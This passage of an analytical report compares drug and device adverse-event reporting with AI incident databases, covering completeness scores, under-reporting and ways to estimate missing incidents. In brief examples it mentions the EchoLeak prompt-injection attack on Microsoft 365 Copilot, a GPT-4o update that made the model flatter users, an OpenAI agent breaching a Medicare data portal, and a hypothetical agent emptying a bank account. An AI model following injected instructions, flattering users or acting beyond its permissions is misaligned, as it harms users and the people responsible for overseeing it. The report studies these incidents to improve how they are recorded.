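| Outcome | 30% |
| Patient's sex | 30% |
| Patient's age | 30% |
| Dose, country, reporter's occupation, type of report, free-text comments | 10% each |

The formula multiplies what remains after each penalty:

score = (1 − P1) × (1 − P2) × … × (1 − P10)

Each P is the penalty for a missing item, or 0 if the report contains that item. If the woman's report lacks the timing and the outcome, it scores 0.5 × 0.7 = 0.35. If it also lacks the dose, it scores 0.32. A report with none of the ten items scores 0.07. The penalties add up to 220%, so subtracting them would give many reports a negative score.

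The program deducts less for vague information than for missing information. A report that gives only an age group, such as "adult", loses 10%, while one that gives no age loses 30%. When a report lists several suspect drugs or reactions, the program scores each drug-reaction pair and averages the scores.

The score measures how much information a report contains, not whether that information is true or suggests that the drug caused the reaction. A drug start date that falls after the reaction counts in full, even though it makes the drug an unlikely cause. The program also ignores dates that appear only in the free-text narrative.

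### Which reports are complete

Bergvall and colleagues count a report as well documented if it scores above 0.8. Such a report has all five items with the larger penalties and is missing at most two of the others. Of the 3.3 million reports that entered VigiBase between January 2007 and January 2012, 13% met this standard, and the median score was 0.41.

Well-documented reports made up 24% of those from doctors, 16% of those from pharmacists and 4% of those from consumers. Consumers left out age far more often than doctors but gave the reason for treatment slightly more often. In Denmark and Norway, more than 60% of consumer reports were well documented. Denmark's online form for patients was easy to use and focused on the key facts. The low figure elsewhere may therefore reflect poor forms and little follow-up more than any inability of patients to describe what happened.

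Countries differed even more than professions. Italy had the highest share of well-documented reports, at 65%, and Tunisia, Spain, Portugal, Croatia and Denmark all exceeded 50%. The countries with the best results contacted doctors or patients when a first report lacked important information. The Italian and Spanish systems ran largely on paper, so these countries did not necessarily have better technology. Only 11% of reports in the current international electronic format were well documented, compared with 22% in the simpler format it replaced. But different countries and companies used the two formats, so the format itself may not explain the gap.

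Later studies suggest that completeness has improved only a little. *Global patterns and trends in spontaneous reporting systems* gives a mean VigiBase score of 0.35 before 2015 and 0.38 since. Bergvall and colleagues had found an average of 0.45 for reports up to January 2012, so the two studies probably calculated the score differently, and the direction of change is more informative than the level. National results still vary widely. *The completeness of adverse drug reaction reports in South Africa* found that 11.3% of that country's 2017 reports were well documented. *High-quality reports and their characteristics in the Japanese Adverse Drug Event Report* found that 52.8% of 607,361 reports in Japan's national database were. Part of the difference may come from the data sources, because a national database can hold details that never reach VigiBase.

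Reports often leave out timing, the omission that carries the heaviest penalty. *Mining the FAERS database reveals new safety signals for 120 mg denosumab* examined reports on a drug that protects the bones of cancer patients. Only 29% of the cases had enough data to calculate how long after treatment the reaction began.

### Whether feedback raises the scores

Uppsala Monitoring Centre uses vigiGrade mainly to discuss data quality with the countries that send reports, according to its *vigiMethods*. Bergvall and colleagues describe two times this led to a fix.

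In 2011 the average score of American reports fell from 0.45 to 0.30. The reports had begun to give the unit of age in the wrong format, so VigiBase treated every American patient's age as missing. After the centre told the FDA, the problem was corrected in later versions of VigiBase. In the same year, the centre noticed that Italian reports lacked outcomes. The Italian authorities resubmitted all their reports with outcomes, and Italy went from having no well-documented reports to the highest share of them among countries with at least 1,000 reports.

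Both repairs recovered information that the national authorities already had. They are good evidence that a completeness score can reveal a faulty data transfer. We cannot tell from them whether feedback leads doctors to write fuller reports, because that would require comparing doctors who received feedback with doctors who did not.

### Late device reports

Manufacturers generally have 30 days after learning of a reportable event to report it to MAUDE. *Late adverse event reporting from medical device manufacturers* (Everhart, Karaca-Mandic and colleagues, 2025) checked how often manufacturers meet that deadline by comparing the date each one said it learned of an event with the date the FDA received the report. BMJ Group's *Late adverse event reporting may prevent early detection of patient safety concerns* gives the results for 4.4 million MAUDE reports from September 2019 to December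 2022.

| When the FDA received the report | Reports | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Within 30 days | 3,146,957 | 71% |
| After 31 to 180 days | 197,606 | 4.5% |
| After more than 180 days | 402,891 | 9.1% |
| Unknown, because dates were missing or invalid | 685,094 | 15.5% |

Roughly 600,000 reports were demonstrably late, or 16% of those with usable dates. BMJ Group's announcement opens with a figure of more than 1.2 million late reports, a total reached only by adding the reports without usable dates. Some of those were probably late too, but nobody can tell how many.

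At least 1,004 of the 13,587 death reports arrived late. Among reports with usable dates, those for high-risk devices were late more often (22.4%) than those for low-risk devices (6.9%). The dates come from manufacturers, so a company that misstated when it learned of an event could appear to have reported on time.

Three manufacturers and 13 devices accounted for more than half of the late reports. According to MedTech Dive, the researchers suggest more active FDA enforcement. The agency could start with the few companies that filed most of the late reports, but nobody has tested whether this would work.

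The FDA has shortened a different delay, the one between receiving a report and publishing it. In March 2026 it launched the Adverse Event Monitoring System (AEMS), which replaces FAERS and publishes reports in real time instead of quarterly. The FDA scheduled AEMS to replace MAUDE as well by the end of May. Faster publication helps outside researchers, but it doesn't help with reports that manufacturers haven't yet submitted. Morgan Lewis' *Adverse Events Centralized* (2026) notes that the launch did not change companies' duties to submit reports.

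Tighter deadlines may also make reports less complete. The share of well-documented drug reports has fallen from about 25% before 1980, and Bergvall and colleagues ask whether rules such as the 15-day deadline contributed. They did not test this, and the decline also coincided with mandatory reporting by companies. The same question will arise under New York's 72-hour rule for frontier AI developers, who may not know the cause of an incident within three days, so a quick first notice is most useful if someone has to complete it later.

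### What a device identifier can and cannot show

A unique device identifier (UDI) is a code on a device's label. One part identifies the manufacturer and model, and another can give production details such as a batch or serial number. The FDA added UDI fields to its public device data in October 2022, but its *Device Adverse Event Overview* warns that some reports lack the code and that nobody has validated the codes in the others. The code is also missing from many patients' health records. Eglovitch (2024), in *GAO*, reports that the US Government Accountability Office considers this a key obstacle to the FDA's plans to monitor devices through such records.

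Even a correct identifier does not include the device's settings. In 2014 Bill Maisel, then chief scientist of the FDA's device branch, told cardiologists that the identifier would not show how a particular patient's heart device was programmed (McCarty, *Maisel*, 2014). Two patients could have the same model with different settings, only one of which might be dangerous.

Sometimes the physical evidence is missing as well. *Descriptive analysis of postmarket surveillance data for hip implants* found that reports were often incomplete and that hospitals often did not return the suspect implant, so the manufacturer had nothing to examine. An AI developer has a similar problem if it has retired the model involved in an incident and can no longer run it.

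### AI-enabled devices in MAUDE

Reports on medical devices that contain AI come closest to a direct test of device reporting on AI systems. *A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices* (Babic, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) linked 823 such devices to 943 MAUDE reports from 2010 to 2023 and compared how often these reports lacked basic facts with how often reports on devices in general did.

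| Missing field | AI-enabled devices | All devices |
|---|---|---|
| Where the event happened | 100% | 90.1% |
| Whether the reporter was a health professional | 73% | 43% |
| Date of the event | 32% | 21.9% |
| Reporter's occupation | 30% | 12.7% |

AI may not be the reason for the difference. Two products, a laboratory system for identifying microbes and a blood glucose meter with a smartphone app, account for 594 of the 943 reports. People use the glucose meter at home, and they may be harder to question than hospital staff. In one report, the manufacturer wrote that the user refused to help investigate. In another, it had tried several times to reach the user and received no reply. The location field is almost always empty for other devices too, so it is even weaker evidence about AI.

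Follow-up can establish what went wrong and still leave a report's coded fields largely unchanged. A patient had serious chest pain after HeartFlow's heart-scan analysis wrongly gave a negative result. The company traced the error to a human analyst, not to its software, but the record's event type is still "injury". Babic and colleagues consider that label inaccurate, although they note that FDA rules include user error among the reportable causes. A more serious problem is that MAUDE has no field for tracking mistakes by analysts, so anyone who counts coded events will miss what the investigation found.

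Some AI faults would not show up even in a complete record. Suppose a program gives a patient an 80% chance of having a disease, and she is healthy. The program may be working well, since one in five such patients should be healthy. If it gives 100 patients the same estimate and only 30 have the disease, its estimates are too high, but no individual report would reveal this. Babic and colleagues propose that manufacturers also report every quarter on major changes to training data or conditions of use. These reports could help explain why a device has become less accurate, but nobody has yet measured their effect.

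### What an AI incident record needs

When an AI agent causes harm, an investigator has to consider its design, its surroundings and its behaviour during the incident as possible causes. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) identifies the facts needed to distinguish between them. The table compares the paper's main requirements with what public databases offer.

| Fact | Question it helps answer | What public databases usually hold |
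|---|---|---|
| Exact model and system version | Did an update cause the failure? | Names of products and companies |
| System prompt (the developer's standing instructions) | Did those instructions cause the behaviour? | Nothing, unless a news story quotes it |
| User's request and any outside text the agent read | Was the request unclear, or did an attacker hide instructions? | Whatever a news story quotes |
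| Tools and permissions | Could the agent do more than the task required? | Very little |
| Activity log | At which step did things go wrong? | Nothing |
| Deployment setting | Does the failure depend on where people use the system? | Broad labels, such as sector or country |

Ezell and colleagues conclude that the AIID, AIM and AVID do not systematically record what an investigator needs, because they depend on public information and voluntary submissions. The researchers based this conclusion on how the databases work and did not count empty fields. They discuss the AIID and AIM in more detail than AVID.

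For example, public advisories on EchoLeak, an email attack on Microsoft 365 Copilot, don't specify whether the language model mistook the attacker's hidden instructions for the user's, or recognised them as suspicious and followed them anyway. The two failures could need different repairs. Ezell and colleagues would want the log, the model's written reasoning, and the documentation of Microsoft's defences before and after the fix. Investigators would need to read the written reasoning with caution, because it doesn't always match the process that produced the model's answer.

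They suggest dividing this information by sensitivity. An incident report would give the exact version, describe the tools and include a redacted log. The developer would keep the full log, the system documentation and a history of changes for investigators who ask. Companies are often reluctant to disclose such material, and some of it may no longer exist. According to Ezell and colleagues, Anthropic deleted users' inputs and the model's outputs after 30 days by default, but kept them longer if they violated its usage policies. Allmendinger and colleagues found a median gap of 117 days between a harm and its database date, so an investigator who first learned of an incident from a database could easily find that the logs had already been deleted.

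The Agent Incident Registry comes closest to measuring how complete the information on AI incidents is. Its designers created fields for technical details that general databases leave out, and they mark a field as unknown when the source doesn't contain the information. Kumar and colleagues report that the agent's level of access to its tools is unknown in all 487 records, and that whether any safeguard worked is unknown in 390 (80%). Adding fields to a database therefore won't produce the facts if the public sources lack them. The researchers' employer sells security products for AI agents, which might influence the incidents they look for, but this would hardly explain a field that is unknown in every record.

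### One product name, several systems

An AI product's name may refer to several systems in a single year. On 25 April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, and the model began to flatter users and agree with them too readily. An incident record that identifies the model only as "GPT-4o, April 2025" could refer to the version before or after that update.

Behaviour can also change while the underlying model stays the same. In May 2025 someone altered the system prompt of xAI's chatbot Grok, which then began to mention an alleged "white genocide" in South Africa during unrelated conversations. Ezell and colleagues use both cases to show how a developer's choices can cause a whole class of incidents. An identifier for the model alone would not have recorded the change to Grok, much as a UDI does not record the settings on a heart device.

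A useful AI record would give the model version and configuration, including the system prompt and tools. If the version isn't public, the exact date and time of the failure are the best substitute, because the developer can match them against a log of changes. The date of a news article isn't enough, because the system may have been updated several times between the failure and the article.

### Follow-up, corrections and withdrawn reports

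New facts about a drug case often arrive after the first report. The international reporting format lets the sender submit a follow-up under the original case number, and the newest version supersedes the earlier ones. If the whole case proves to be a mistake, for example because the patient never took the drug, the sender can nullify it and state the reason. According to FDA's device overview, an update to a FAERS case arrives as a separate report and does not overwrite the earlier one. Analysts must select the right version. *Ephedrae Herba-Associated Adverse Events*, a study of Korean reports on herbal medicines, kept only the latest follow-up for each case, which removed 30 of 1,054 reports.

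The older versions are still worth keeping because they let someone reconstruct what a regulator knew when it decided to issue a warning or to wait.

Follow-up information on an AI incident usually comes from another news article, a company statement or a court document. The AIID's editors can attach it to the existing incident. AIM may treat an article published months later as a new incident, so a correction can create a second record and leave the error in the first.

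The Agent Incident Registry handles identifiers more like a drug database and never reuses a number. Its curators merged 115 duplicates among 602 candidates, and they keep a list showing where each candidate went, so other researchers can check every merge. Kumar and colleagues also planned a process for correcting the content of records that would be independent of their employer, but it was not running when they froze the data in September 2026. A software company that disputed its record would therefore have had to complain to that employer, which sells security products.

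Retracted stories and legal outcomes need different treatment. If a newspaper retracts the only article behind a record, the database no longer has evidence that the event happened. It could mark the record as withdrawn and keep its number and the reason, as is done for drug cases. A court ruling in the company's favour may mean only that the company was not legally responsible for a harm that did occur, and a settlement often leaves the facts undecided. Since the AIID records alleged harms, neither outcome makes its record wrong, but anyone counting proven harms needs to know about both. The main AI databases don't seem to have published a rule for retractions or legal outcomes, and nobody seems to have measured how often their records are out of date.

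### An illustrative completeness score for AI incidents

Bergvall and colleagues expected others to adapt vigiGrade by choosing different items or penalties, and *Vigi4Eudra-score* has done so for EudraVigilance. The version below, for AI agents, is only an illustration, with invented penalties, and nobody has tested it.

| Missing item | Illustrative penalty |
|---|---|
| What the system did before the harm, from a log or transcript | 50% |
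| Exact version, or the date and time of the failure | 30% |
| Instructions and other text the system received | 30% |
| Tools and permissions | 30% |
| Outcome, including who suffered what harm | 30% |
| Deployment setting | 10% |
| Safeguards, and whether they worked | 10% |
| Type of source | 10% |
| Date when someone last checked the record | 10% |

Consider a hypothetical record based on a news story about an agent that emptied a customer's bank account. The story describes the loss and the setting, and an editor has added the source type and the date of the last check. The other five items are missing, so the record scores 0.5 × 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.9 = 0.15. A lawsuit then makes the full transcript public, including everything the agent received, and the score rises to 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.9 = 0.44. If the developer later discloses the version, tools and permissions, the score rises to 0.9.

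Some items will not apply to every system. A program that ranks job applicants may have no tools, and its record should not lose points for not listing any. Babic and colleagues likewise counted "not applicable" as a completed field.

Under these penalties, every record in the Agent Incident Registry would lose 30% of its score for unknown permissions, so none could pass vigiGrade's threshold of 0.8. A single total would therefore be a poor way to pick out the best public records at present. The share of records that contain each item would be more useful, just as the Italian authorities learned what to fix more from the missing outcomes than from the low average. Researchers could test whether the total means anything by giving investigators high-scoring and low-scoring records and comparing how often they identify the cause that a full internal investigation had established.

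## Under-reporting and uneven reporting

A completeness score covers only submitted reports. If a woman with jaundice recovers at home and her doctor doesn't report the case, the database has no record of it. To measure how often this happens, researchers need a list of cases that doesn't depend on anyone's decision to report.

### How many drug reactions go unreported

*Under-reporting of adverse drug reactions* (Hazell and Shakir, 2006) reviewed 37 studies from 12 countries. In each study, researchers searched intensively for reactions, for instance in hospitals or general practices, then checked how many had been reported to a local, regional or national scheme. In the median study, 94% of the reactions had not been reported, and the middle half of the studies ranged from 82% to 98%.

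Doctors did not reliably report serious reactions either. In general practice, a median of 95% of all reactions and 80% of the more serious ones went unreported. In hospitals, the median for serious reactions was 95%. In studies that each looked at one serious reaction to one drug, it was 85%.

The 94% figure includes some reactions that regulators have little interest in. Many schemes ask doctors mainly for serious or unexpected reactions, so regulators lose little information when a doctor doesn't report mild nausea from a drug known to cause it. The figures for serious reactions are therefore more worrying than the overall figure.

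Estimates for particular reactions and drugs vary even more. The review *Adverse drug reaction management in hospital settings* describes a Canadian study of toxic epidermal necrolysis, a life-threatening reaction in which large areas of skin peel away. Only 4% of 674 cases over six years reached the national programme. At one Australian centre, staff had submitted reports for 71.6% of 81 patients with severe skin reactions, but a single hospital with an interest in the subject is probably not typical.

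In *Empirical estimation of under-reporting*, Alatawi and Hansen (2017) estimated what share of expected adverse events reached FAERS. They divided the number of reports by estimates of how many people used each drug, then compared the result with the rate that labels and published research would predict. For statins, the share ranged from roughly 0.01% to 44%, depending on the event. For biological drugs, it ranged from 0.002% to more than 100%. A true reporting rate can't exceed 100%, so in those cases FAERS must have contained duplicates or mistaken reports, or their estimate of expected events was too low.

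### Why uneven reporting misleads more

If doctors reported exactly 6% of every kind of reaction, an analyst could still compare drugs, because every count would be too low by the same proportion. The comparison fails when the share of reactions reported differs between drugs. In the invented example below, equal numbers of patients take two drugs, and drug B causes twice as many liver injuries. The uneven reporting rates are the two ends of Hazell and Shakir's middle range.

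| | Drug A | Drug B |
|---|---|---|
| True injuries | 1,000 | 2,000 |
| Reports, if doctors report 6% for both | 60 | 120 |
| Reports, if doctors report 18% for A and 2% for B | 180 | 40 |

In the last row, the safer drug has 4.5 times as many reports. Multiplying both counts by a standard correction factor would not change that ratio.

Uniform under-reporting still does harm, mainly by delaying discovery. If an analyst needs three reports before noticing a problem, about 50 people will have had the reaction by then at a 6% reporting rate, and about 150 at a 2% rate.

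Reporting also varies between places and over time. The consumer publication Worst Pills, Best Pills describes a study in which the rate of direct consumer reports to the FDA differed substantially between US counties. In the European Union, reports to EudraVigilance increased after changes to the law took effect from 2012. *Patterns of Spontaneous Adverse Drug Reaction Reporting in Germany* attributes the increase mainly to non-serious reports from people who are not health professionals. The total would therefore rise steeply even if medicines had become no more harmful.

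### Why health professionals don't report

In 1976 the British physician William Inman listed what he called the "seven deadly sins" of doctors who fail to report adverse drug reactions. *Factors Associated with Underreporting of Adverse Drug Reactions by Health Care Professionals* (García-Abeijon, Costa and colleagues, 2023) uses an expanded version of that list to sort the reasons for under-reporting found in 65 studies from 36 countries.

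| Reason for not reporting | Studies that found it | Average share of respondents who gave it |
|---|---|---|
| Not knowing what to report, or how | 86% | 38% |
| Lack of time, effort or interest | 85% | 33% |
| Belief that drugs on the market are safe | 46% | 29% |
| Reluctance to report a mere suspicion | 45% | 27% |
| Doubt that anyone can tell whether the drug was the cause | 34% | 34% |
| No reporting form available | 34% | 37% |
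| Fear of a lawsuit | 29% | 20% |
| No feedback on earlier reports | 9% | 29% |

The two columns measure different things, and the share of studies depends partly on what each questionnaire asked. For example, only six studies found lack of feedback to be a reason for not reporting, but an average of 29% of respondents in those studies gave it. A missing form was nearly as common a complaint as not knowing the rules, and it is much easier to fix.

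In these surveys, workload and uncertainty about what caused a reaction matter more than fear of being sued. But the surveys record what people say about themselves, and a doctor may find it easier to admit to being busy than to being afraid of a lawsuit. None of the 65 studies described the people who didn't respond, and only three compared professionals who had reported a reaction with those who had not.

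### What has increased reporting

The best evidence on education comes from *An Educational Intervention to Improve Physician Reporting of Adverse Drug Reactions* (Figueiras, Herdeiro and colleagues, 2006), a trial of more than 6,000 physicians in northern Portugal. The researchers randomly assigned whole clusters of doctors, so that colleagues who might discuss the training would be in the same group. Some clusters received group teaching sessions about reporting and a reminder card, and the others received neither.

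Doctors in the trained clusters reported about ten times as many reactions as those in the control clusters. The 95% confidence interval is wide, from about 4 to 28 times, but even the lower end is a large effect. Reports of serious reactions rose almost sevenfold, and reports of unexpected reactions rose even more. The training therefore brought in useful reports as well as trivial ones, although these figures don't measure how fully the doctors filled in the forms.

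The effect was greatest in the first four months and then weakened. García-Abeijon and colleagues, who include two of the trial's researchers, cite other studies in which the gains from training faded, and they recommend repeating the training periodically. Even a tenfold rise in reporting would leave 80% of reactions unreported if only 2% had reached the database before.

Another approach relies less on doctors remembering to report. Swiss law requires health professionals to report serious reactions, including any that puts a patient in hospital, yet earlier studies found that they reported only 3–12% of drug-related admissions. In *Increasing the reporting of adverse drug reaction‐related hospitalizations*, Weber, Bartel and colleagues (2026) searched about 23,500 admissions to four hospitals for likely drug reactions, using the diagnosis codes that Swiss hospitals already assign to every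 patient. They read 814 of the flagged patients' records and sent the regulator 200 reports.

The same hospitals had previously sent an average of 18 reports a year, with a high of 62 in 2021. Checking a record took a median of one minute and preparing a report took eight, so the whole exercise would need about 40 hours. The study had no control group, but a change in doctors' habits could hardly explain such a large increase.

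More reports do not always bring proportionally more new knowledge. Of the 200 cases, 56 were acute poisonings, many involving familiar drugs such as benzodiazepines and opioids. If only a few hospitals adopt the method, it could also make national data more uneven by over-representing the drugs those hospitals use.

### New drugs and the Weber effect

Doctors may watch a new drug more closely than an old one. In 1984 J. C. P. Weber studied anti-inflammatory painkillers in the United Kingdom and found that reports of side effects peaked at the end of a drug's second year on the market, then declined. Later writers generalized this pattern as the Weber effect. If it held everywhere, an analyst comparing reports for a two-year-old drug and a ten-year-old one would tend to see the newer drug as more dangerous than it was relative to the older one.

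Weber's own finding was narrower, since the decline came from mild reactions while reports of serious ones stayed fairly constant. British guidelines at the time also called for prescribers to pay special attention to a drug during its first two years, which could have produced much of the pattern.

Hoffman, Dimbil and colleagues (2014), in *The Weber Effect*, looked for the Weber effect in 334,984 FAERS reports on 62 drugs approved between 2006 and 2010. On average, reports rose for about nine months after approval and then levelled off. Only six of the 42 drugs with enough data for a formal test showed the expected decline after the second year. *Diverging Safety Signals*, a European study of three drugs for spinal muscular atrophy, found the effect in only one.

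This is good evidence against assuming that the number of reports will peak in the second year. It is weaker evidence about doctors' willingness to report, because the FAERS study had no data on how many people took each drug. If use kept growing while reports stayed level, doctors were reporting a smaller share of reactions. Hoffman and colleagues cite another study that adjusted for use and also found no Weber effect. Four of the five researchers worked for AdverseEvents, a company that analysed FAERS data, so they had some interest in showing that the data were sound.

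### Publicity, warnings and lawsuits

A news story can produce a sudden increase in reports, called stimulated reporting. *The Effect of Television and Print News Stories on the Nocebo Responding* examined a switch to a generic version of the antidepressant venlafaxine in New Zealand. Before news coverage, the national centre received an average of 6 reports a month. The average rose to about 26 after print coverage and 79 during the four months when television ran the story.

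The study's title refers to the nocebo effect, in which people experience symptoms because they expect to. Some of the extra reports may therefore describe real discomfort that the news helped to cause. Others may describe symptoms that patients would have had anyway but would not have reported, and a count of reports can't distinguish these from the first kind.

Official warnings seem to have a less consistent effect. *Stimulated Reporting* (Hoffman, Demakas and colleagues, 2014) compared reporting before and after FDA safety alerts. For 43 drugs, it also used a sham alert date, five quarters before the real one, as a control. Reports rose by at least half after 7 of the real alerts and after 7 of the sham dates.

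That result is weaker evidence against stimulated reporting than it looks, for two reasons. First, the researchers compared the quarters before the alert quarter with the quarters after it, so they could have missed a brief surge in the weeks after an alert. Second, the sham dates fell earlier in each drug's life, when use may have been growing faster, and a rise in reports around that time may even have prompted the real alert. When the researchers looked only at the reactions named in the alerts, over a longer period, reports rose by a median of 59% after the sham dates and fell by 5% after the real ones. It seems unlikely that a real warning would reduce reporting by that much compared with no warning.

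Lawyers' advertising is another suspected cause. In one year, American law firms broadcast more than 53,000 television advertisements about injuries from drugs and devices, and manufacturers have argued in court that such advertising inflates the number of reports. Tippett and Chen (2020) tested this in *Does Attorney Advertising Stimulate Adverse Event Reporting?*, using 412,901 FAERS reports on 28 groups of drugs. They found no significant link between the volume of advertising and reports. Media coverage, Google searches and FDA safety actions did rise and fall with reports.

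The finding on FDA actions seems to conflict with the sham-alert study. Tippett and Chen used weekly and monthly totals, which would show a short surge that quarterly comparisons might miss. But their results are correlations. Journalists may write about a drug because reports are already increasing, and a lawsuit may affect reporting through news coverage even if the advertisements have no effect.

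### Device reports that the public could not see

Some gaps in a public database result from reporting rules rather than doctors' reluctance to report. In the late 1990s the FDA began a programme called Alternative Summary Reporting, which let manufacturers of certain devices send periodic summaries of well-known problems instead of individual reports. The FDA wanted to spare reviewers from reading thousands of nearly identical accounts. But the summaries went into a separate database, which outsiders could not search the way they could search MAUDE.

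In 2019, the Kaiser Health News article *Hidden FDA Reports Detail Harm Caused by Scores of Medical Devices* brought wide attention to the FDA's separate database, which had taken in at least 1.1 million incidents since 2016. For surgical staplers in 2016, MAUDE contained fewer than 100 injury reports, while the separate database received nearly 10,000 malfunction reports. Not every malfunction causes an injury, so these figures don't show that MAUDE missed 99% of the injuries. But a surgeon who searched MAUDE could not have learned from it how often staplers malfunctioned.

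The FDA ended the programme that year and released the old files. It still accepts summaries of many malfunctions, but these now appear in MAUDE. Researchers who compare stapler reports from before and after the change need to account for it, because a change in where reports are filed can look like a sudden rise in failures.

### How AI incidents drop out

Nobody has measured under-reporting of AI incidents as Hazell and Shakir did for drugs, because there is no equivalent of a hospital's patient records to search. Mengesha and colleagues describe a funnel of six stages that an incident must pass through to reach a public database. In one of their examples, a credit-scoring model penalises people in certain postcodes in a country where English is not the main language. The table follows that example through the funnel, with some details added.

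| Stage | How the incident could be lost |
|---|---|
| Detection | Each resident sees only a single refusal |
| Attribution | The bank doesn't say that a model made the decision |
| Recording | Nobody writes down the pattern before the bank replaces the model |
| Disclosure and reporting | No resident can afford to sue, and no journalist hears of it |
| Capture | A local newspaper covers it, but no contributor to the database reads that newspaper |
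| Scope | The article describes general unfairness, so an editor finds no specific incident |

An incident lost at any stage never reaches the database, so small disadvantages at each stage compound. Suppose one kind of incident has an 80% chance of passing each of six stages and another has a 40% chance. About 26% of the first kind would be recorded but only 0.4% of the second, a 64-fold difference.

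Mengesha and colleagues expect the databases to favour sudden, dramatic and clearly AI-related harm to individuals who speak English and can attract attention. Likely entries include a shocking chatbot reply that spreads on social media and a fatal crash involving a self-driving car. They give a moderate chance to harms that face some obstacle to being recorded, such as algorithmic bias that comes to light through litigation, and the lowest chance to slow, diffuse harms to poorer or more remote groups. These rankings are based on reasoning rather than measured probabilities, so they don't show how much more likely one kind of incident is to be included than another.

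The capture stage depends on a small number of people. By the time of the 2026 study, 123 named contributors had made 4,932 (84%) of the AIID's 5,866 submissions. Most of them submit an incident when they happen to read about one, though some also use keyword alerts and translation tools.

The chatbot search found six individual AIID cases for 2025, against an estimated 4 million harmful conversations. Most of those conversations presumably led to no injury that anyone could report, so the comparison gives only a rough idea of the gap, not an under-reporting rate. It still suggests that incident databases are a poor way to count failures that happen in private. Mengesha and colleagues recommend surveys and data from the companies for such harms.

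### Why companies and governments hold back

A company's own engineers are often best placed to see an AI failure and explain it. McGregor, who founded the AIID, wrote in June 2026 that the network of corporate and government contributors he had hoped for had not formed after eight years. He blames liability, because a company's own account of a harm can become evidence in court. He cites a March 2026 verdict against Meta and Google over social media addiction, with about 2,000 similar lawsuits pending, as a sign that the legal risk is growing.

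In his view, this also explains why governments find it easier to collect security data than harm data. Companies and the public both benefit when a government shares information about a software flaw, and governments have decades of practice through the CVE system. Collecting records of harm could increase powerful companies' liabilities, so those companies have more reason to resist it. He therefore advises governments to start with AI security incidents and to label them as such. A bill in the US Congress, H.R. 9333, would define a wider range of incidents and seek a path towards federal reporting.

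McGregor's account draws on years of conversations with companies and officials, but it isn't a measurement. In the surveys of health professionals, fear of lawsuits was one of the less common reasons for not reporting. But the respondents were mostly doctors, pharmacists and nurses, who did not make the drug. An AI developer is more like a drug manufacturer, which might well not report if the law did not require it to.

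His advice could also make the public record more uneven, at least for a while. If governments collect security incidents first, leaked data and hijacked agents will be much better documented than unfair decisions about loans or benefits. He also recommends that companies' in-house lawyers turn incidents into engineering requirements without increasing liability. That could make products safer, but outsiders would learn nothing unless the company also published something.

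Even when an AI company discloses an incident, it may take months to do so. An OpenAI agent breached an Australian Medicare data portal in June 2026, but the Australian government learned of it only in September (Information Age, *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach*, November 2026), so anyone counting AI incidents in July or August would have missed it. The prime minister called the incident "completely unacceptable" but described its direct effects as minor.

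### Which gaps reporting laws can close

A legal duty to report is most useful at the disclosure stage, when a company knows about a serious incident and would prefer not to publicise it. It helps much less at earlier stages, because a provider can't report a harm it hasn't noticed, and the EU duty begins only when a causal link between the system and the harm is at least reasonably likely. People who never learn that a model scored them will not complain to the bank, so the bank may have nothing to pass on.

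The thresholds exclude most ordinary incidents. The Medicare breach would probably fall outside California's definition, since nobody appears to have died or been injured. The EU's definition is broader and could include unlawful discrimination, but the rules that would apply it to most hiring and credit systems have been postponed. According to Mengesha and colleagues, no jurisdiction other than the EU, California and New York had required AI-specific incident reports by May 2026, and none encouraged voluntary ones.

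Even when companies report incidents, confidentiality limits what outsiders will learn from them. Regulators may receive detailed accounts that never reach the AIID or AIM, much as the FDA knew about thousands of stapler malfunctions that surgeons could not find. Publishing regular totals by type of harm would reduce this problem without exposing trade secrets, and researchers could use the totals to estimate how much the public databases were missing.

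The drug and device evidence also suggests that regulators need to check whether people comply with a duty to report. Swiss doctors failed to report most drug-related admissions despite a legal obligation, and at least 16% of device reports with usable dates reached the FDA late. A regulator could look for unreported AI incidents in court filings, consumer complaints or a sample of company logs, much as the Swiss team used diagnosis codes to find unreported drug-related admissions.

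### Estimating the incidents that nobody listed

Epidemiologists use capture-recapture to estimate how many cases are missing from two incomplete lists. Ecologists use it to estimate fish populations by marking and releasing one catch, then checking what share of a second catch is marked.

Suppose one incident database lists 120 events, another lists 80, and 40 events appear in both. The first database has found 40 of the 80 events in the second, or half. If it finds half of all events, and it has 120, the total must be 240:

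estimated total = (events on list 1 × events on list 2) / events on both lists

120 × 80 / 40 = 240

The two lists together contain 160 distinct events (120 + 80 − 40), so the estimate implies that 80 are missing from both.

The result depends heavily on accurate matching. If the person or program comparing the lists misses 10 of the 40 matches, the estimate becomes 120 × 80 / 30 = 320. The analyst would also count 170 distinct events instead of 160, and conclude that 150 were missing. False matches would lower the estimate. AIM tends to split one story into several entries, which would raise the estimate because the extra entries lengthen the list without adding matches.

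The method also assumes that the lists are independent, meaning that an event's presence on one doesn't make it more likely to be on the other. The AIID and AIM almost certainly violate this assumption because both rely on the press, and Mengesha and colleagues think the two lists' sources overlap substantially. An event that many newspapers cover is likely to be on both lists, while an obscure one is likely to be on neither.

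In the invented example below, the lists have the same lengths and overlap as before, but there are really 720 events.

| | Well-publicised events | Obscure events | All events |
|---|---|---|---|
| True number | 60 | 660 | 720 |
| On list 1 | 54 | 66 | 120 |
| On list 2 | 40 | 40 | 80 |
| On both lists | 36 | 4 | 40 |

The formula still gives 240, a third of the true total. Most of the overlap comes from the 60 famous events, which makes both lists look far more complete than they are. Two lists that both favour well-publicised events will generally produce an estimate that is too low.

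An analyst who could separate the two groups would get the right answer by applying the formula to each. The estimate would be 54 × 40 / 36 = 60 for the well-publicised events and 66 × 40 / 4 = 660 for the obscure ones. With real data, an analyst could divide events by country, language or type of harm, though publicity would still vary within each group. The estimate for obscure events is also sensitive to small errors because the overlap is only four events. If the analyst missed one of those matches, the estimate would rise from 660 to 880.

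Dividing the data cannot recover harms that had no chance of reaching either list, such as credit decisions that nobody traced to a model. A better second list would come from a source that doesn't depend on journalists, such as consumer complaints or the confidential reports regulators now receive. A regulator could compare its own reports with the AIID and publish the estimate without revealing any individual case. It would have to limit the comparison to incidents severe enough for the law to cover. The estimate could also be too high if companies reported mainly the incidents that journalists had missed, because the overlap would then be too small.

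## Automated and mass-submitted reports

Automation and bulk filing can change a database in four ways. A hospital program can detect a likely drug reaction and draft a report for the doctor. A company or law firm can file hundreds of reports from its own list of patients or clients. A language model can fill in the coded fields of reports already received. Someone can use a language model to invent a report about an event or flaw that never existed. Analysts who group all of these as "automated reports" will misjudge their quality, because a drafted report may be among the best documented in the database, and an invented one is worthless even if it looks complete.

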